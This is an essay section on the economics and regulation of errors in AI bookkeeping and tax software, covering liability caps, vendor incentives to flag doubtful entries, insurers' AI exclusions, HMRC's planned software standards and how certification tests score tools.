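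Whether the vendor or its customers can catch the loan error more cheaply depends on how many customers the vendor has. A company can compare its loan balance with the lender's statement once a year in ten minutes, which costs about $10 at $60 an hour. Suppose the vendor could spend $100,000 to add a rule that holds payments to lenders until someone explains them. With 5,000 customers who have loans, the rule costs $20 each, and the customers' own checks are cheaper for the first two years. With 500,000 such customers, the rule costs 20 cents each, which is less than a single check.

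The party that can prevent an error at the lowest cost will do so only if it knows there is something to prevent. The customer knows what the payment to First National was for, and the vendor knows (or could find out) how often its tool miscodes such payments. So there is a good case for making customers responsible for facts that only they have, and vendors responsible for recognizing when a fact is missing. Bargaining costs also support this division, since one vendor can change its product for everybody, while thousands of small businesses cannot each negotiate with Intuit.

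Present contracts leave nearly all of the loss with the customer. That would be efficient if customers checked the records, but Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's *Least-Cost Avoidance* suggests why they may not. It studies accidents that either of two parties could prevent, when neither knows what care costs the other. Each party's care also protects the other from liability, so both take too little care. A bookkeeping vendor may likewise assume that customers review the entries, while customers assume that the vendor tested the tool.

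The legal system costs money too. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that Calabresi counted three kinds of cost: accidents and their prevention, the spreading of losses, and administration. A lawyer who charges $400 an hour would use up the full value of a $1,200 dispute in three hours, so few customers will bring such a claim, even a strong one.

### What a cap does to the vendor's choices

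Under the escalation rule, the more a mistake costs, the more confident the tool must be before it posts an entry without review. A vendor that pays $50 for each review will set the required confidence based on what a mistake costs the vendor, not the customer.

| What the vendor expects to pay for the loan error | Review if confidence is below |
|---|---|
| $3,600, the customer's whole loss | 98.6% |
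| $1,200, the contract's cap | 95.8% |
| $300, if only one customer in four claims the $1,200 | 83.3% |
| Nothing | Never |

At the tool's 97% confidence, the cap cuts the vendor's expected loss from $108 to $36. That is less than the $50 cost of a review, so the vendor posts the entry without one.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed the general version of this problem for people and companies too poor to pay in full for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm has the same reason to be careful as someone who could cause $30,000 of harm. Vendors aren't poor, but a liability cap has a similar effect. The comparison is limited because the victims in Shavell's model cannot prevent the accident and never agreed to the risk. A software customer accepted the cap and could have checked the loan balance.

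Shavell also found that the problem is smaller when a party is liable only for carelessness. Suppose a $25 automated check would cut the chance of a loan error from 3% to 1.5% and save the customer $54 on average, so it is worth running. A vendor that is liable for every error, up to $1,200, saves only $18 in expected liability by running the check and will skip it. If the vendor is liable only when it skipped the check, running it removes the whole expected liability of $36, so the vendor will spend the $25. A clear duty to run certain checks could therefore prevent more errors than a promise to pay for every mistake, even if the cap stays in place. But if only half the customers claimed, the $36 would fall to $18 and the vendor would skip the check again.

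In practice, a vendor rarely pays for reviews. Instead, it sends the customer a question, and customers may tire of questions and leave. If one question in a thousand loses a customer who pays $1,200 a year, each question costs the vendor $1.20 on average. Even a vendor with capped liability would then ask about any loan payment it was less than 99.9% confident about. A vendor with no liability still has no reason to ask except to protect its reputation.

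This would produce too many questions, because the vendor ignores the customer's time. If answering takes $5 of the customer's time and a mistake would cost $100, the tool should ask when its confidence is below 93.8%, but a vendor that counts only its own $1.20 will have it ask below 98.8%. Customers would notice the extra questions and complain, so the market would probably limit them. Customers are much less likely to notice when the tool fails to ask a question it should have asked.

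Liability can also discourage a vendor from recording how uncertain its tool is. If a log shows that the tool posted an entry with 60% confidence, the customer's lawyer will use it against the vendor. A blanket instruction to "check everything" carries no such risk, and existing contracts already rely on instructions of this kind. But it doesn't show the customer which entries are doubtful, because it applies equally to a fuel receipt and a loan.

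### Can reputation, guarantees and demanding buyers do the job?

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) make the strongest academic case against relying on liability. They argue that companies often make products safer without the threat of lawsuits, because customers abandon products that hurt people. One of their examples is Tylenol, a painkiller that lost much of its market in 1982 after somebody poisoned capsules in shops. They also report that studies of several widely sold products found no measurable gain in safety from product liability.

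Their argument is weaker for bookkeeping errors, which do not make the news. It depends on consumers and regulators noticing problems with popular products, but a business that never checks its loan balance won't notice an error in it and will go on recommending the tool. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* says that people rarely know the exact chance of harm from a product, and suggests that a rough sense of the expected cost is enough. Buyers of accounting software lack even that, since vendors publish how many transactions their AI has processed but not how many it got wrong.

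Polinsky and Shavell make an exception for strangers, such as fishermen harmed by an oil spill, because a company loses no sales when it harms people who are not its customers. A bank that lends money relying on a borrower's wrong accounts is in the same position, because it didn't choose the borrower's software and can't punish the vendor by switching to another product.

Accuracy guarantees are better evidence that the market can work. Some vendors guarantee their tax calculations, which suggests that vendors will accept responsibility when they can test the result and competition pushes them to. A useful guarantee for bookkeeping would cover entries that the tool posted without asking and exclude those it had flagged. A vendor that paid the customer's $3,600 loss on unflagged loan errors would have the right incentive to ask about the payments. None of the main vendors includes such a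 guarantee in its terms.

Professional buyers are harder to fool than small businesses. Accountants under ICAEW's guidance have to test new versions, listed companies need evidence about a vendor's controls for their auditors, and some professional advice already favors tools that can answer "unknown". Vendors that want their business therefore have a reason to supply confidence ratings and audit trails. Yet professional buyers have not obtained better promises in standard contracts, which usually still cap the vendor's liability at a year's fees. Large companies may negotiate better terms in private.

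A good reason not to make vendors refund every penalty is that customers would then have less incentive to find the loan agreement or answer the tool's questions. A sensible rule would excuse the vendor if it had asked a specific question and the customer had skipped it or answered wrongly, but not if it had only shown a general warning at the bottom of the screen.

### Would liability make the software too expensive?

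Polinsky and Shavell estimate that for every dollar victims receive through product liability, the parties spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. Suppose 2% of a vendor's customers suffer the loan error each year, for an average loss of $72 across all customers. If the vendor had to compensate them, and each dollar of compensation cost another dollar in legal expenses, it would have to raise its $1,200 fee by $144, or 12%. Customers would get back an average of $72 of that increase.

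On these figures, liability leaves customers better off only if it prevents more than half of the errors. If the vendor adds the expected claims to its price and changes nothing else, customers pay $144 to recover $72. A guarantee that pays automatically, without lawyers, would cost much less to run. The legal costs in Polinsky and Shavell's estimate also come largely from injury disputes, where the parties argue about pain and suffering, whereas the size of a tax penalty is easy to prove.

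Higher prices could push some small firms back to spreadsheets, which have their own mistakes, and could drive out small vendors. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that requiring companies to hold assets or insurance may keep those with few assets out of an activity altogether. A start-up with a better-calibrated product might be unable to afford insurance that Intuit could easily buy. Under the present caps, nobody has had to measure these effects, and there is no good evidence yet on how large either would be for accounting software.

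### What insurance covers

Insurers could push for accuracy where customers cannot, because they see many claims and can charge careless clients more. Much of the news in 2026 has been about insurers refusing to cover AI. In October, Recamara (2026) reported in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* that brokers were urging businesses to check their policies. According to an Australian trade report, *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" exclusions.

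The best-known AI insurance exclusions matter little when financial records are wrong. They come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of Verisk that writes standard policy wording for American insurers. Since January 2026, ISO has offered three optional forms that exclude harm arising from generative AI from general liability policies, described in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (such as defamation). CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from policies that cover finished products and work, as set out in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025).

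Even before January 2026, general liability insurance would not have paid for a tax penalty or the loan error, so the new forms remove no coverage for them. The forms would matter if an accounting firm's chatbot accused a client's supplier of fraud and the supplier sued.

Accountants' mistakes fall under errors and omissions cover, also called professional liability or malpractice insurance. AI exclusions are appearing in these policies too, according to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*. Big "I" quotes an "absolute" exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". Read literally, this exclusion could cost an accountant their cover because a client's AI software had prepared the ledger, even if the accountant never used an AI tool.

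It is unclear how common AI exclusions are in insurance policies. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August, but this figure counts records rather than policyholders. Thrift, in *Who's Liable When Your AI Agent Makes a Bad Call?*, a post for an accounting software company's blog, writes that state regulators have let large insurers, including Chubb and Travelers, add AI exclusions to several kinds of policy.

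| Policy | What it normally covers | Would it pay for the loan error? |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage, defamation | No, with or without an AI exclusion |
| Errors and omissions | Clients' losses from professional mistakes | Yes, if the accountant was careless and no exclusion applies |
| Cover for AI errors | Other people's losses from AI output | Possibly, for an accounting firm whose client lost money |

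A few insurers sell the third kind. Testudo, which arranges cover through the Lloyd's of London market, designed its policy to pay for a third party's financial loss from negligent errors in AI output. An accounting firm could use it if its tool's mistake cost a client $3,600. The company in the loan example could not, because the penalty is its own loss.

Testudo also will not yet insure AI developers or vendors that sell AI products as a service, reasoning that they already have technology errors and omissions insurance. It covers businesses that use other companies' AI, so its premiums put no direct pressure on the companies that could fix the tools.

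Thrift reports that HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, launched an AI liability policy for small and mid-sized businesses in March 2026, and that separate AI policies offer limits from $2 million to $50 million. Rosanes, however, found no "admitted" product (one from a state-licensed insurer) to replace the excluded cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*, that most companies have no AI-specific policy.

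Insurers have reason to be cautious. They can cover thousands of house fires because they mostly happen separately, but a faulty update to one AI model could miscode loans for thousands of businesses in the same month, and all of them could claim at once.

### Do insurers reward careful use?

In Shavell's 1986 model, an insured client takes as much care as it should if insurers can see how careful it is and adjust the premium to match. If they can't, insurance weakens the client's reason to be careful. Insurers find it much easier to check a physical safety device than the quality of a company's staff training.

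The same is true of accounting firms. An insurer can ask for proof that a firm's software blocks the year-end close until every loan balance matches the lender's statement. But it can't easily tell whether a bookkeeper who approved 300 entries read them. So premiums could encourage compulsory reconciliation more effectively than attentive review.

Malpractice insurers are moving somewhat in this direction. Soupel (2026), in *How AI Risks Can Affect Accounting Firms' E&O Insurance*, reported in November that commercial insurers increasingly consider how businesses use AI when they set premiums and terms. Graham (2026), in *Drafting an AI Policy that Actually Works*, advises accounting firms to adopt a written policy and oversee AI use rigorously. A written policy is easy to inspect, but a firm with an excellent policy can still post every batch with a single click.

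The insurance broker Howden gives more useful advice in *What are the biggest AI risks facing professional services firms?*, which recommends that firms keep important prompts and outputs, the sources they checked, the reviewer's approval and, where it matters, the version of the tool. An insurer that asks for these records can see how much care a firm took. It could also ask how many entries the software flagged in a year and what staff did about them. A firm that resolved 200 flags is probably safer than one whose software never raised any, though an insurer that counted flags as a sign of trouble would conclude the opposite.

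Testudo promises not to carry out invasive, time-consuming audits, which makes its policy easier to buy but means it knows less about how careful its clients are. The San Francisco start-up Harbor, by contrast, raised $10 million to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Constant monitoring comes close to the case in which Shavell's model works best. The monitor would still have to recognize a loan payment coded as an expense, the same problem the bookkeeping tool failed to solve.

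Insurance exclusions for AI claims don't reward accuracy. An insurer that excludes these claims no longer has a reason to care how well its clients use AI, and a firm that fears an exclusion has a reason to keep quiet about its tools. In Britain, insurers probably have less freedom to exclude accountants' AI mistakes. Reed Smith, in *AI explained*, expects such claims will usually fall within the minimum terms of the professional insurance that ICAEW member firms hold. McDonald, writing for an Australian insurance provider in *When AI tools go wrong*, says AI has not changed the core principle of professional indemnity cover.

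### HMRC's software standards

Governments can also regulate the software directly. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that decide whether liability or regulation will work better: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party can pay, whether anyone is likely to sue, and what each system costs to run. Vendors know far more than tax authorities about how their models fail, which favors liability. Liability caps and the small size of each claim favor regulation. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that using both is generally better than either alone.

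HMRC has gone further than the IRS. In guidance published on January 28, 2026 for developers who use generative AI, it expects software to let users identify the source data, see how the product processes it and understand the model's limitations. It also expects software to flag "nuanced tax rules, complex scenarios or specific guidance" and suggest further investigation or professional advice. ICAEW's *HMRC sets expectations for AI in tax software* (2026) notes that these expectations broadly match the professional bodies' own guidance for accountants.

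A developer can meet HMRC's call for a reminder about users' responsibility with one fixed sentence, but flagging the right items is harder because the software must tell doubtful items from routine ones. A vendor in a hurry will add the reminder first. HMRC also does not approve products, so a vendor that flags doubtful items well cannot advertise an official endorsement.

HMRC's plan of March 26, 2026 would turn some of these expectations into standards. HMRC intends to develop the plan's five themes with the software industry.

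| Theme | What HMRC is considering | Likely effect on the loan error |
|---|---|---|
| Product integrity | Testing calculations before release | None, because the arithmetic is right |
| Supporting correct outcomes | Prompts and warnings as users enter data | Could make the software ask what the payments were for |
| Data accountability | Audit trails and HMRC access to transaction data | Would help show afterwards who posted the payments |
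| Error management | Detecting, reporting and fixing errors | Could make a vendor that found the fault report and correct it |
| Misuse and fraud prevention | Features that limit large-scale abuse | None, because nobody meant to cheat |

The second theme does the most to encourage honest reporting of doubt, because it concerns what the software shows the user before a mistake reaches a return. The fourth would require a vendor to disclose when it discovers a fault affecting thousands of customers, which no current contract does. Sub-postmasters would have benefited from such a duty. But a vendor that must report every fault it finds has a reason not to look for any, so the duty to report works properly only alongside a duty to test.

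HMRC planned to draft detailed standards between April and autumn 2026, test them with software companies until early 2027, and evaluate and refine them in mid to late 2027. The dates are indicative, and HMRC promises a transition period afterwards. For now the plan creates no new enforceable requirements. HMRC can already suspend or remove a product's access to its systems if the vendor breaches its terms for developers, but doing so over a bad prompt would be drastic because it would also stop the vendor's customers from filing.

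The standards will cover only software that connects to HMRC's systems. If a British company keeps its books in one product and files through another, the standards will apply only to the filing product, even though the mistake may happen in the bookkeeping product. They would also not cover a general chatbot that tells an owner to deduct a loan repayment, unless it connected to HMRC.

### Calls for American standards

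The United States has nothing comparable for bookkeeping software. The IRS alert of June 2026 concerns practitioners, not vendors. Four months earlier, the former congressman Ryan Costello asked the Treasury Secretary in a letter for federal standards. He listed the main ones in Bloomberg Government: disclosure when AI helps to prepare a return, a ban on some uses in complex tax matters, mandatory human oversight, and more audits of inadequately supervised AI work. Without federal standards, he expects states to write conflicting rules.

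These measures would help most with the worst products, such as services that automate claims for research credits and leave the client to face the audit. They would do less for honest reporting. If taxpayers had to tick a box to disclose AI use, most returns would soon have a tick and the IRS would learn little. If ticking the box made an audit more likely, some people would leave it blank. The IRS would learn more if taxpayers disclosed the particular item in doubt, as HMRC already invites taxpayers to do for uncertain positions.

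If a signature is enough to count as human oversight, the rule rewards signing whether or not the reviewer checked the records. Requiring reviewers to record which outside balances they compared would bring the $50,000 difference to light. Costello is a consultant who presents licensed accountants as the responsible alternative to AI start-ups, and rules like these would bring accountants more work, but that doesn't make the proposals wrong.

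### Software that governments already certify

Several tax authorities already test or certify software, though for other purposes. Since 2011 Portugal has required many businesses to issue invoices with programs that its tax authority has certified. Each program links its invoices in a hash chain, so a shop cannot delete a sale undetected. Canada's tax authority certifies return software before customers can file with it, and the IRS has vendors submit test returns before each filing season.

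None of these schemes checks whether a program chose the right account. Portugal's scheme protects sales records, and the Canadian and American tests mainly show that a program can complete and send a return properly. A company could use certified software for every step and still wrongly deduct the loan principal.

A tax authority could test how well AI tools choose accounts by using invented ledgers that vendors have not seen, but the result would depend on how it scored the questions the tools ask. Suppose two tools each process 1,000 entries. The first asks nothing and gets 20 wrong. The second asks about 60, posts the other 940, and gets 4 of those wrong. A test that counts only correct entries would give the first tool 98% and the second 93.6%.

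If each question costs $5 of the user's time and each mistake costs $300 on average, the first tool costs its user $6,000 and the second $1,500. A certificate based on the simple percentage would therefore push vendors towards the worse tool. HMRC plans to test draft standards with software companies this winter, so it still has time to decide that a question about a doubtful payment should not count as a failure.
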